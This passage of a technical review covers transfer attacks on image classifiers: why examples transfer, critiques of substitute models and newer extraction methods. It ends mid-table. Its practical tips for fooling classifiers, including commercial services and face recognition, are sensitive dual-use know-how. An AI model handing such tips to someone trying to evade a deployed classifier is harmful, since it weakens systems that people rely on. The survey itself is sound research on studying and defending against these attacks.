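Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, also found cosines close to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, measured at the intermediate images of white-box attacks. A large number of inputs helps the attacker less here. With 784 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the surrogate's score in the illustration would move by 8.4, but with a cosine of 0.05 the target's would move by only 0.42. Suya and colleagues suggested that the gradients of deep networks are noisy, so that small differences between images change them a lot. Two networks could then have different slopes at a single point even if their boundaries run in the same general direction.

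Each gradient can be split into a part that both models share and a part peculiar to each. If the shared parts are identical, the peculiar parts are unrelated, and both gradients have the same length, then a cosine of 0.04 means that the shared part accounts for 4% of each gradient's squared length. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses the same split and places most of the peculiar part in fine, pixel-level detail. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) offers some evidence about gradient noise. With an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, randomly resizing the image at each step of an attack, which averages out some of the noise, raised the average transfer rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With a robust surrogate, whose gradients have little noise to remove, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen present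 noise only as a candidate explanation.

Papernot and colleagues found that the gradient signs of substitute and target agreed on MNIST, which looks like the opposite result. For each pixel, they counted how often both signs were positive across the test images and compared this with the frequency expected if the two models were unrelated. They combined the differences into a chi-square score, which is larger the further the signs are from independent. The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and grew as the substitute trained.

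With 10,000 images, however, a chi-square test can detect a very weak relation, so these scores show that the gradients are related but not that they are close. The scores also predict transfer poorly, since the substitute with the target's own architecture had the lowest score but the highest transfer rate. Papernot and colleagues offered the test only as an intuition and left a formal treatment to others.

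### Why a chosen wrong class is harder to reach

An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class scores higher than the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the attacker's chosen class scores highest. Suppose, in the photograph example, that on the target model the nearest wrong class is 1 point behind the correct class and the attacker's chosen class is 6 points behind. A full step closes a gap of 19.4 points on the surrogate, so both attacks succeed there. On the target model, the untargeted attack requires a cosine of about 0.05 between the two models' gradients, while the targeted attack requires about 0.31. Gradients as weakly aligned as those of the ImageNet networks might be enough for the untargeted attack but would be far too weakly aligned for the targeted one.

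In the maps of the anemone fish, no network's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so for at least 979 classes there was no targeted example anywhere on that plane. Different networks also tend to misclassify the same adversarial images, but they often give them different wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues made untargeted examples on one network with a single gradient step, pairs of different networks that both misclassified an image gave it the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases.

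### Steep targets and smooth surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the linear picture into a general formula. They treated the target's loss near the original input as a straight slope. Let $g$ be the target's gradient and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. If the attacker moves a distance $\varepsilon$ in $L_2$ along $\hat g$, the target's loss rises by about

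$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert} = \varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. An attacker with the target's parameters would follow $g$ itself and gain $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. The length $\lVert g \rVert$ depends on the target alone, and a target with a steep loss is easier to fool from any surrogate.

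A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input would vary if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same data. When that variability is high, an attack on the surrogate tends to end at a peak in the loss that other models don't have. Examples can also transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A. Swapping the models leaves the angle between their gradients unchanged, but it changes how steep the target's loss is and how variable the surrogate's loss is.

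To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of several kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, logistic regressions and small neural networks. One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. The simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than complex ones of the same kind. The simpler surrogates made better attacks on average, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. Attacks kept more of their white-box effect when the surrogate's and target's gradients had a higher cosine similarity. Experiments on Android malware gave broadly the same results.

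An attacker can't measure the cosine or the target's steepness without the target's gradient, so the remaining practical advice is to choose a simple, smooth surrogate. It is unclear how well this advice applies to larger models, since the neural networks in the digit experiment had only two hidden layers of 50 units each. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found no consistently best surrogate architecture for attacks on commercial cloud services. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, grouped them into tenths, and concluded that a surrogate's robustness did not predict transfer. But the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and ten groups are too few to rule out a real effect in either direction.

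The evidence that gradient alignment matters is better, because researchers have changed it deliberately. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, half trained to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports the same tendency on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), a study of power-grid attack detectors, found no significant correlation between the cosine similarity of the gradients at the original inputs and the damage to the target. However, it covered only a handful of model pairs, and there was a problem with how one surrogate was fitted.

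### How many directions two models share

The gradient is the best direction for an attack, but other directions also work. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss $m$ times as much as an error requires. A step of the same size in another direction is still enough if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least $1/m$. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that meet this condition is $m^2$, rounded down, as long as the input has that many dimensions. If the gradient step is five times as strong as necessary, there are 25 such directions. In the photograph example, where a full step moves the score by 19.4 and the margin is 1, there would be 376. Two perpendicular attacks can therefore fool the same model.

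They then counted these directions on MNIST, allowing an $L_2$ change of 5, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18.

| Type of network | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

Tramèr and colleagues found that fully connected networks shared a 25-dimensional space of adversarial directions, and people usually repeat this figure, as *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) does. Convolutional networks, which are closer to real image classifiers, shared only about two dimensions. Still, when the researchers combined the convolutional surrogate's directions at random, 63% of the resulting changes fooled the target.

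They also found that, in the adversarial direction, an image was on average 1.64 from the surrogate's boundary, and the boundaries of the two networks were only 0.32 apart. A change of length 5 goes far past both. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap to 0.63, which was too little to stop the attack. This explains why large changes transfer so much better than the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which stops just past the surrogate's boundary and may not reach the target's.

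The boundaries may be close together because the models learn from similar data. To test the effect of the data alone, the researchers shifted each 3 and 7 in MNIST a distance of 4 towards the average image of the other digit, without using a model to choose the direction. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a convolutional network's fell from 99.9% to 76%. Ilyas and colleagues later made a broader argument, which *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises. They argued that datasets contain features that help predict the class but that small changes can disturb, and that many kinds of models learn to rely on these features.

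However, two models can both be easy to fool without being fooled by the same inputs. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to identify the digit, but a linear model can't. After training on these images, each model was still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other. The altered dataset is artificial, and the researchers left open whether the same happens with any real dataset.

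### Can an attacker tell which example will transfer?

All these explanations concern average transfer rates. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) asked whether an attacker can know in advance that a particular example will work. They argue that some attackers cannot risk failure, such as someone who alters their face to get past an airport's recognition system and would not accept even an 80% chance of success. Whether an example transfers depends on where the target's decision boundaries lie around that input. Those boundaries depend on the training data, the algorithm and the network's random initial weights, and an outsider cannot know the initial weights. Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting transfer is practically impossible without the target's parameters, and that the threat from attackers who fear failure can probably be ignored. *Reasoning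 Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) still cites this conclusion.

Their experiments assumed the attacker knew a great deal about the target. They trained one MNIST surrogate and 100 targets that differed from it only in their starting weights. From each of 1,000 test images, they made 100 adversarial examples on the surrogate and counted how many of the targets each one fooled. They repeated this on CIFAR-10 with larger networks and 100 images. They also tried the MNIST surrogate against 100 random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote.

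| Targets | Average share of targets fooled | Spread among examples from one image | Spread among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same architecture | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, random forests | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The spreads are standard deviations, and they weaken the conclusion. On MNIST, examples made from the same image did about equally well, while results varied widely between images. The choice of image is therefore a good predictor of how well an example will transfer, although Katzir and Elovici take the same pattern as a sign that transfer is local and hard to predict. An attacker with this much knowledge could train 100 networks, as they did, and find the few images whose examples fool 80 of them. Those examples would then have about an 80% chance of fooling one more network of the same kind.

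Transfer seems even more predictable in the CIFAR-10 figures. With an average share of 0.36, the standard deviation can be at most 0.48, and only if every example fools either all the targets or none. A value of 0.45 means that most examples must have been close to one of these extremes. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that perfect transfer was extremely rare, unless many examples fell just short of it.

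The choice of attack also partly explains the low average on MNIST. Katzir and Elovici used a version of HopSkipJump, which searches along a model's decision boundary, partly because its examples end up very close to that boundary. The distances measured by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such examples are the most likely to fail to cross the target's boundary. An attacker who wanted examples to transfer would use the whole perturbation budget to push them well past the surrogate's boundary.

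In another experiment, they trained a second CIFAR-10 surrogate with different starting weights and made matching examples on both. The untargeted results agreed in 80% of cases. When they left out pairs in which neither example fooled any target, agreement fell to 27%, and they concluded that an attacker can't rely on tests in the lab. But this leaves out the shared failures, which an attacker who fears failure would particularly want to recognise. The matching examples were also different images, each made on its own surrogate, so the experiment doesn't test whether one model can predict what a given example will do to another.

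Demontis and colleagues' best evidence comes from the random forests. An example's success against the neural networks had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success against the forests, so an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is would learn little from testing on the wrong kind. The examples' high average success against the forests seems to reflect a weakness particular to the forests. One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a single pixel was above 0.002, so almost any change to that pixel could alter the answer.

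Elovici later co-wrote a paper with contrary evidence, *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022). Its method ranks candidate examples by how likely they are to transfer, without access to the target. Random selection succeeded about 20% of the time. Choosing the top-ranked candidates raised the success rate to near the highest possible level, and to 100% in some scenarios. The method can pick the best image or, if the image is fixed, the best change to make to it.

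So attackers can estimate their chances, but they can't be certain an attack will work. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the consequences of failure. Someone with hard-label access may lose only one query and run some risk of detection. The person at the airport has only one attempt. They can choose how to alter their face, but they can't swap it for one whose alterations would transfer better.

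## Why did later researchers call substitute models impractical?

Papernot and colleagues had fooled small classifiers with a substitute trained on the labels those classifiers returned. From 2017 onwards, other researchers gave six reasons between them for doing without the substitute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the target's gradient from its scores. Brendel and colleagues searched along the target's decision boundary using only labels, and Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, made that search faster. In 2019, Suya and colleagues first tried examples made on local models against the target, then started a query-based search from those that failed. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a detector for query-based attacks and explained why they considered substitutes the lesser threat.

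| Charge | Who made it | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Training a substitute is cumbersome | Brendel and colleagues, 2017 | Nothing |
| It needs many queries, or data like the target's | Chen and colleagues, 2017; Brendel and colleagues, 2017; Suya and colleagues, 2019 | Nothing |
| It has worked only on simple datasets | Chen and colleagues, 2017; Brendel and colleagues, 2017; Suya and colleagues, 2019 | No substitute on a large dataset |
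| Success is low, especially on large models | Chen and colleagues, 2017; Li and colleagues, 2020 | Substitutes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Defences against it exist | Brendel and colleagues, 2017; Brunner and colleagues, 2018; Li and colleagues, 2020 | A substitute against one hardened CIFAR-10 classifier |
| A failed example leaves the attacker nothing to improve | Brunner and colleagues, 2018 | A pretrained surrogate on ImageNet |

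Four of the five papers offered a rival attack, and most of the criticisms come from their introductions and reviews of earlier work. Only Chen et al. and Li et al. tested Papernot et al.'s method itself, although Suya et al. tried retraining ready-made local models on labels from the target.

### The tests behind the charges

Chen and colleagues started from 150 test images and ran five rounds of augmentation, which takes 4,800 labels if the set doubles each time. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which should help the attacker. They then attacked the substitute with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and with the C&W attack, a slower white-box method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest successful $L_2$ change. The table shows how often the target made the intended error.

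| | MNIST, any wrong class | MNIST, chosen class | CIFAR-10, any wrong class | CIFAR-10, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute with FGSM | 40.6% | 7.48% | 76.1% | 11.48% |
| Substitute with C&W | 33.3% | 26.74% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |

The substitute's best result, 76.1%, came when every colour value could change by up to 102 of its 255 steps, enough to ruin a photograph. The targeted results were poor throughout.

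The comparison with ZOO is uneven, though, because ZOO needs the target's scores and the substitute method needs only labels. Part of the gap therefore comes from the extra information in the scores. ZOO also uses far more queries. At each step it estimates the gradient for 128 pixel values, using two queries for each. On MNIST it may take 3,000 steps, or 768,000 queries, for a single digit, and it can repeat the whole process up to nine times.

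Chen and colleagues listed the substitute attack's ImageNet results as "N.A." They argued that the attacker would need a network with capacity similar to that of the target, Inception-v3, and a "tremendous amount" of augmentation to train it. Yet they allowed ZOO 384,000 queries per photograph. An attacker with that many labels might train a substitute that also works for every later photograph, but none of the five papers tried this.

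Their timings also bear on the claim that substitutes are cumbersome. Training a substitute took 6.16 minutes for MNIST and 7.81 for CIFAR-10, after which FGSM needed a few thousandths of a second per image. ZOO took 1.38 minutes per MNIST image and 3.43 per CIFAR-10 image. An attacker with at least five MNIST images or three CIFAR-10 images would therefore finish sooner with the substitute, although more of the attempts would fail. Brendel and colleagues were concerned instead with the choices a substitute requires. Their own attack has two settings, which it adjusts as it runs, while someone training a substitute must choose an architecture, a training procedure and an augmentation method, and bad choices can greatly reduce the transfer rate.

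Brendel and colleagues write in their abstract that transfer attacks need access to the training data, but they later acknowledge that Papernot and colleagues replaced most of it with synthetic images. So the objection applies mainly to surrogates trained independently of the target.

Brunner and colleagues have better evidence for the criticism about failed examples. They used PGD on a pretrained surrogate to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class for each. The success rate was 7% after 500 queries and only 9% after 15,000, while Brendel and colleagues' unmodified Boundary Attack went from 1% to 33%. Successful transfers came almost at once, and further attempts hardly helped. But the surrogate was fixed, so it was not updated using the target's answers.

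An attacker can still use an example that fails to transfer as the starting point for a query-based search. Suya and colleagues tried this against an ordinary MNIST classifier, and with one search method it cut the average number of queries per successful search from 3,248 to 770. Their searches used the classifier's scores, but they expected the same benefit with less information.

The evidence that defences stop these attacks is more limited. Brendel and colleagues cited a defence by Tramèr and colleagues that trains the target on adversarial examples from several other models, and which had withstood nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. Li and colleagues used Papernot and colleagues' method to attack a combination of three CIFAR-10 networks trained on PGD examples, and none of the attacks succeeded. The appendix describing this test gives no success rate for the same attack on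 undefended networks, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the defence.

### Why larger tasks are harder to copy

The objection about scale was the most common and the least tested. Larger tasks usually have more inputs, more classes and more varied images, and these cause different problems.

The effect of more inputs is easiest to see with a flat boundary. Suppose an attacker has found a point on it and queries $m$ random points around that point. The attacker multiplies each point's offset by +1 or −1, depending on its label, and averages the results. With $n$ inputs, the cosine between this average and the direction straight across the boundary is about

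$$\sqrt{\frac{2m}{2m + \pi n}}.$$

The attacker needs about 410 labels to reach a cosine of 0.5 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and about 79,000 for the 150,528 values of a colour photograph. The number of labels needed for a copy of a given quality therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs. But an attack on a photograph can work with a much worse copy, because many tiny changes add up. A cosine of 0.05, which was almost enough in the earlier photograph example, takes only about 590 labels.

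Real decision boundaries curve, so a direction learned at one point may be useless around another image. A substitute therefore has to be roughly right around every image the attacker might want to alter. Without this curvature, a large number of pixels would not make copying the classifier hopeless.

A substitute has more boundaries to learn when there are more classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and 1,000 classes form 499,500. Many of those pairs share no boundary, but each label gives information only about the classes near one point. The attacker also needs seeds from every class. With ten seeds per class and six doublings, 1,000 classes would take 640,000 queries, compared with 6,400 for ten classes. At the price quoted earlier for a commercial classifier, 640,000 queries would cost about $1,500. A serious attacker could afford that, but the resulting substitute might not be useful.

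Varied images are probably the biggest obstacle to training a substitute model. Brendel and colleagues suggested that the method worked on MNIST because images of the same digit differ little from one another. Jacobian-based augmentation shifts the pixels of an existing image by a fixed amount. A handwritten 7 altered this way may still resemble other people's 7s, but an altered photograph of a dog shows the same dog with added noise, never a different dog, angle or setting. Each round of augmentation doubles the set, but the queries stay close to the original seeds.

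The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds another objection, the amount of computation needed to train a substitute. It considers the attack feasible for smaller models, but says only a handful of companies could train a substitute for GPT-3, a large language model. This judgement concerns copying a model's whole behaviour, and an attacker who only wants to cause errors may not need to copy as much.

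### Fewer queries and no real images

One response was to choose the queries better. Li (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, used white-box attacks on the substitute to generate candidate images, then sent only some of them to the target. Active learning selects the examples whose labels should improve the model most, such as those it classifies with the least confidence. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this cut the number of queries by more than 90% without lowering the attack's success rate, and the substitute was more than 85% similar to the target. Suya and colleagues knew of this result but still objected that the attack needed many queries and had limited success on complex targets. The method weakens the first objection, but tests on two small datasets can't show whether the attack works on complex targets.

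Other researchers tried to do without any real images. *DaST* (2020) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns from them. According to *Back in Black* (2021), the target labels the generated images, the substitute trains on those labels, and the generator learns to spread its images evenly over the target's classes. The tests again used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the substitutes did better than the baselines in targeted attacks.

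Related work on model extraction, also called model stealing, aims to reproduce the target's accuracy, and the copy can then be used to make adversarial examples, among other things. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes a method that needs only labels and outperformed an earlier one while using 500 times fewer queries. It was also the first to try this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) addresses a weakness of the image generators used in such attacks, which tend to produce images that the substitute already classifies confidently, so labels for them add little to its training. The method also trains the substitute on altered copies of images that the target has already labelled, which requires no extra queries. It beat earlier methods on five datasets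 and a real online service.

These reductions start from very high query counts. According to Shi, Zhang and colleagues, whose own method is described next, two other recent extraction methods need millions of queries. A generator that starts from scratch needs many queries because it must learn what photographs look like from the target's labels alone. When the same researchers limited five earlier extraction methods to 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, none produced a copy that was more than 13.4% accurate, compared with 10% for random guessing. The generated images looked almost like random noise.

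### Substitutes trained on diffusion-generated images

*Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ready-made image generator to supply the variety that augmentation lacks. The generator is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text description. The attacker prompts it with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, produces 200,000 images and shrinks them to the target's input size. The attacker first trains the substitute on these images, using the class names as labels, then sends some of them to the target, once each, and trains the substitute further on the target's answers.

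The copies were much better than earlier ones for the same number of label-only queries:

| Dataset | Classes | Queries | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 81.51% |
| ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 92.26% | 69.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 150,000 | 79.89% | 60.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 200,000 | 64.55% | 45.97% |

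The substitute reached 87% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 76% on CIFAR-100 and 71% on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the latter two took at least 30 times as many queries. This is some direct evidence that more classes make copying harder, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the generated images. On CIFAR-10, the substitute was already 80.6% accurate before it saw any of the target's answers, and 200,000 queries raised this only to 87.86%. It is therefore closer to a surrogate trained independently and then adjusted somewhat to copy the target. On CIFAR-100, the target's answers mattered more, raising accuracy from 45.5% to 60.51%.

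The researchers tested adversarial examples only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They allowed 150,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is far smaller than the budget in the early digit experiments. The next table gives the label-only results on CIFAR-10 with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD.

| How the attacker trained the substitute | Any wrong class | Chosen class |
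|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 10.76% | 3.19% |
| DaST | 11.94% | 3.71% |
| Best earlier data-free method, from 2022 | 55.43% | 29.76% |
| Diffusion-generated images | 70.79% | 70.72% |

The 98.68% success rate in the abstract is for attackers who see scores. With labels alone, the best rate is 70.79%. That figure is a little uncertain, because the paper also has a CIFAR-10 curve that rises from 68.79% at 10,000 queries to 99.32% at 200,000. The paper does not specify whether the attacker saw scores, but the accuracies on the curve match those of the label-only copies. Oddly, causing a chosen misclassification was as easy as causing any error, though it was much harder with every other method in the comparison.

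The first two rows help to interpret Li and colleagues' test of a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier. If Papernot and colleagues' attack succeeds only about 10% of the time on an undefended network, a 0% success rate on a defended one is weak evidence that the defence works.

Shi and colleagues also found that the attack's success rate rose quickly during the first five passes over the generated images and then gradually fell, while the substitute's accuracy kept improving. They advise attackers to stop training early. This fits the earlier finding that an accurate copy is not always the best one to attack, so the good accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNette can't be used to judge how well the attack works on those datasets.

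### Copying the target around one image

*Contract And Conquer*, from March 2026, avoids much of the scale problem by training its substitute on the target's answers only near the image under attack. The label-only version works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 images from a dataset that the target did not train on, and keep the 299 closest to the image under attack.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a small network on these labels and the image's own.
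3. Run a white-box attack on the small network within a set distance $\delta$ of the original image, and send the result to the target.
4. If the target still gives the right answer, add the failed example and its label to the training set, shrink the search region around that example, and go back to training.

The last step answers Brunner and colleagues' charge, because each failure corrects the substitute at a place where it was wrong.

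The method comes with a proof that it finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, if three conditions hold. The substitute's scores must not change faster than some rate $\gamma$ anywhere in the region. The substitute must also reproduce every label it trained on with a confidence margin of at least $c$, where the margin is half the gap between its top two scores. And the white-box attack must fool the substitute in every round. The number of rounds is then at most

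$$\frac{\ln(\delta\gamma / c)}{\ln(1/t)},$$

rounded up, where $t$ is the factor by which the region shrinks.

After enough rounds, the region around the last failed example is so small that the substitute's scores can't change enough to alter its label there. Since the substitute has learned the target's label for that example, it gives the same label to the whole region. If the attack can still find a wrong label in the region, the target must have given that wrong label to the previous example, so the attack had already succeeded.

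The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the third condition. If the target has no adversarial example within the region, a substitute that keeps learning from its failures will eventually be impossible to fool there too, and the guarantee no longer applies. The authors say that users can check the conditions in practice, and they list relaxing this one as future work. The bound can also be large. It is 481 rounds with the paper's values of $\delta = 0.125$ and $t = 0.99$ and illustrative values of $\gamma = 100$ and $c = 0.1$. In the ImageNet experiments, the attacker had 500 queries and used 300 of them for the first training set, so the good results there probably come more from the repeated training than from the guarantee.

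Those results are still the best evidence that training on labels can work on large photographs. The method fooled two ImageNet classifiers on all 100 test images, with about 490 queries per image. The average $L_\infty$ change was 0.153 on the first classifier and 0.165 on the second, or about 39 and 42 of 255 steps, well above the usual 16. (Both averages exceed the stated search distance of 0.125, which the paper does not explain.) HopSkipJump also had a 100% success rate, but with an average change of at least 0.361, so the size of the change is more informative than the success rate. On the first classifier, the substitute's average change was smaller than the 0.180 of the best query-based method. All the attacks were untargeted.

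### Which charges still hold

The criticism that substitute models require either many queries or suitable data still holds. Generators that start without real images have needed enormous numbers of queries, and the methods that use few queries get their images from a diffusion model or a collection of similar photographs. Both sources are easy to find for everyday objects but would be much harder to find for malware or a company's private categories. An attacker who doesn't know the class names also can't prompt a diffusion model for images of those classes.

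The claim that substitutes work only on simple datasets is out of date, but none of this work shows that one substitute, trained from labels alone, can reliably produce small adversarial changes for arbitrary ImageNet photographs. *Contract And Conquer* avoids this problem by training a substitute afresh for every image, often several times, which makes it more cumbersome than the methods Brendel and colleagues criticized. Low success is still a fair criticism of the original method, which succeeded about 11% of the time on CIFAR-10 at a realistic budget, but not of every later method.

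Brunner and colleagues' criticism applies only to an attacker who keeps the surrogate fixed and ignores the target's answers. Defences against transfer attacks were never a good reason to prefer query-based attacks, since targets can be hardened against those too, and Blacklight is designed to detect them.

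## How often do adversarial examples transfer between large image classifiers?

Very few researchers have trained a substitute for an ImageNet classifier on the labels that classifier outputs, so most measurements on large photographs use surrogates trained independently of the target. The measured transfer rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. They depend mainly on whether the attacker needs the target to output a particular wrong class, how much the image may change, and whether the target was trained on adversarial examples.

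### Five networks and a commercial service

In 2016 Liu and colleagues used five networks (three sizes of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For the targeted attack, they hand-picked a wrong class that had little to do with each photograph. They made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the other four. They also made examples on four networks at once and tried them on the fifth. The table gives the share of examples that succeeded on each target network.

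| Target | Any wrong class, one surrogate | Any wrong class, four surrogates | Chosen class, one surrogate | Chosen class, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Untargeted examples made with one surrogate usually transferred, but targeted ones almost never did. Allowing larger changes to the image did not help the targeted attack. Even when Liu and colleagues counted a targeted example as successful if the chosen class was among the target model's top five predictions, the highest success rate was 10%.

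These were the large changes mentioned earlier, with a root mean square of about 23 brightness steps. An attack limited to $\varepsilon = 16/255$ cannot exceed 16 on this measure, so these examples would not be typical of a modern test.

To attack several networks at once, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{k} \alpha_k J_k(x')_t\Big),$$

where $J_k(x')_t$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to the chosen class $t$, and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one. Liu and colleagues gave the four networks equal weight. They reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another.

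Averaging the gradients of several surrogates could help because the parts peculiar to each network partly cancel out, while the shared part remains. If any two networks' gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.04, the average of four has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with a fifth network's gradient. With an unlimited number of surrogates, this would rise to 0.2. But in practice, examples made with a single gradient step on the ensemble transferred no better than those from one network. The gains in targeted transfer came from 100 rounds of optimisation.

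The ensemble's targeted examples also needed larger changes, with a root mean square of about 30 steps. They worked best on the ResNets, which each had two close relatives among the surrogates, and worst on GoogLeNet, which had none. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark, reports a similar result for untargeted attacks. A baseline attack on four convolutional networks fooled those networks more than 99% of the time, but fooled four transformers, a newer type of network, only 32% to 68% of the time.

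Liu and colleagues then sent their examples to Clarifai, a company that sells image classification. Clarifai's classifier was a harder test than the digit models that Papernot and colleagues had trained on commercial services, because the researchers knew nothing about its training data. It also used its own list of labels, so they had to judge for themselves whether an attack had succeeded. When they altered a photograph of a pug so that it would be classified as "sea lion", Clarifai returned "sea seal" and "ocean", which are close enough to the target to count as a success.

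Clarifai gave a label close to the chosen class for 18% of the targeted examples made on an ensemble and 2% of those made on VGG-16. It more often gave labels unrelated to the true content, doing so for 76% of the ensemble's examples and 57% of VGG-16's. There were only 100 examples of each kind, so the 18% is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 27%.

### Eighteen networks and their families

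*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested transfer between 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, using each as a surrogate for every other, which gave 306 pairs. It used 1,000 photographs, excluding those that the surrogate misclassified before any change. The main comparison used iterative FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper's formulas imply, each could change by up to 76 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

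Even with such a large budget, most examples transferred well only within a family. For ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks, untargeted examples made on one network fooled others in the same family nearly 100% of the time, but often did much worse on networks outside it. Targeted examples transferred far less often, even though Su and colleagues counted a success if the chosen class was among the attacked network's top five predictions.

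The two VGG networks were an exception, since their examples transferred well to all the other networks. Transfer in the other direction was sometimes poor, as with Inception-v2's examples against the VGG networks. Su and colleagues suggest that the later networks all build on VGG's plain convolutional design. In Liu and colleagues' untargeted test, VGG-16 tied with ResNet-152 as the best surrogate, but it mattered less whether the surrogate and target belonged to the same family. VGG-16's examples fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, about as often as those from the other two ResNets.

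Transfer rates also depended on the attack. Plain FGSM transferred best, and repeating it more times made transfer worse. The C&W attack transferred worst of the four compared, probably because its small changes move an image only just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

Networks expect images of different sizes, which complicates transfer. Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial example could greatly reduce its success, so they cropped images or added a white border instead. An attacker can do the same only if they know the size the target expects.

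The family effect could also help an attacker who sees only labels. Su and colleagues point out that someone could test a black-box classifier with adversarial examples made on each model family and infer its design from which ones fool it.

Other similarities between classifiers can matter more for transfer than family. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* covers 3,540 pairs of classifiers that separate real images from fakes. Transfer depended most on whether the two detectors were built on exactly the same network for one attack, and on whether they shared training data for another.

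### The least likely of 1,000 classes

Liu and colleagues had aimed for wrong classes unrelated to the photographs. In 2019, Suya and colleagues aimed for an even harder goal, the class to which the target model gave the lowest probability. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used one such class for all images of the same true class, and on ImageNet they chose it separately for each photograph. The attack ran 100 steps of PGD on the sum of the losses of the surrogates, which were ordinary networks.

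| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Small convolutional network | DenseNet | DenseNet |
| Surrogates | Three small networks | Three small networks | ResNet-50, VGG-16, VGG-19 |
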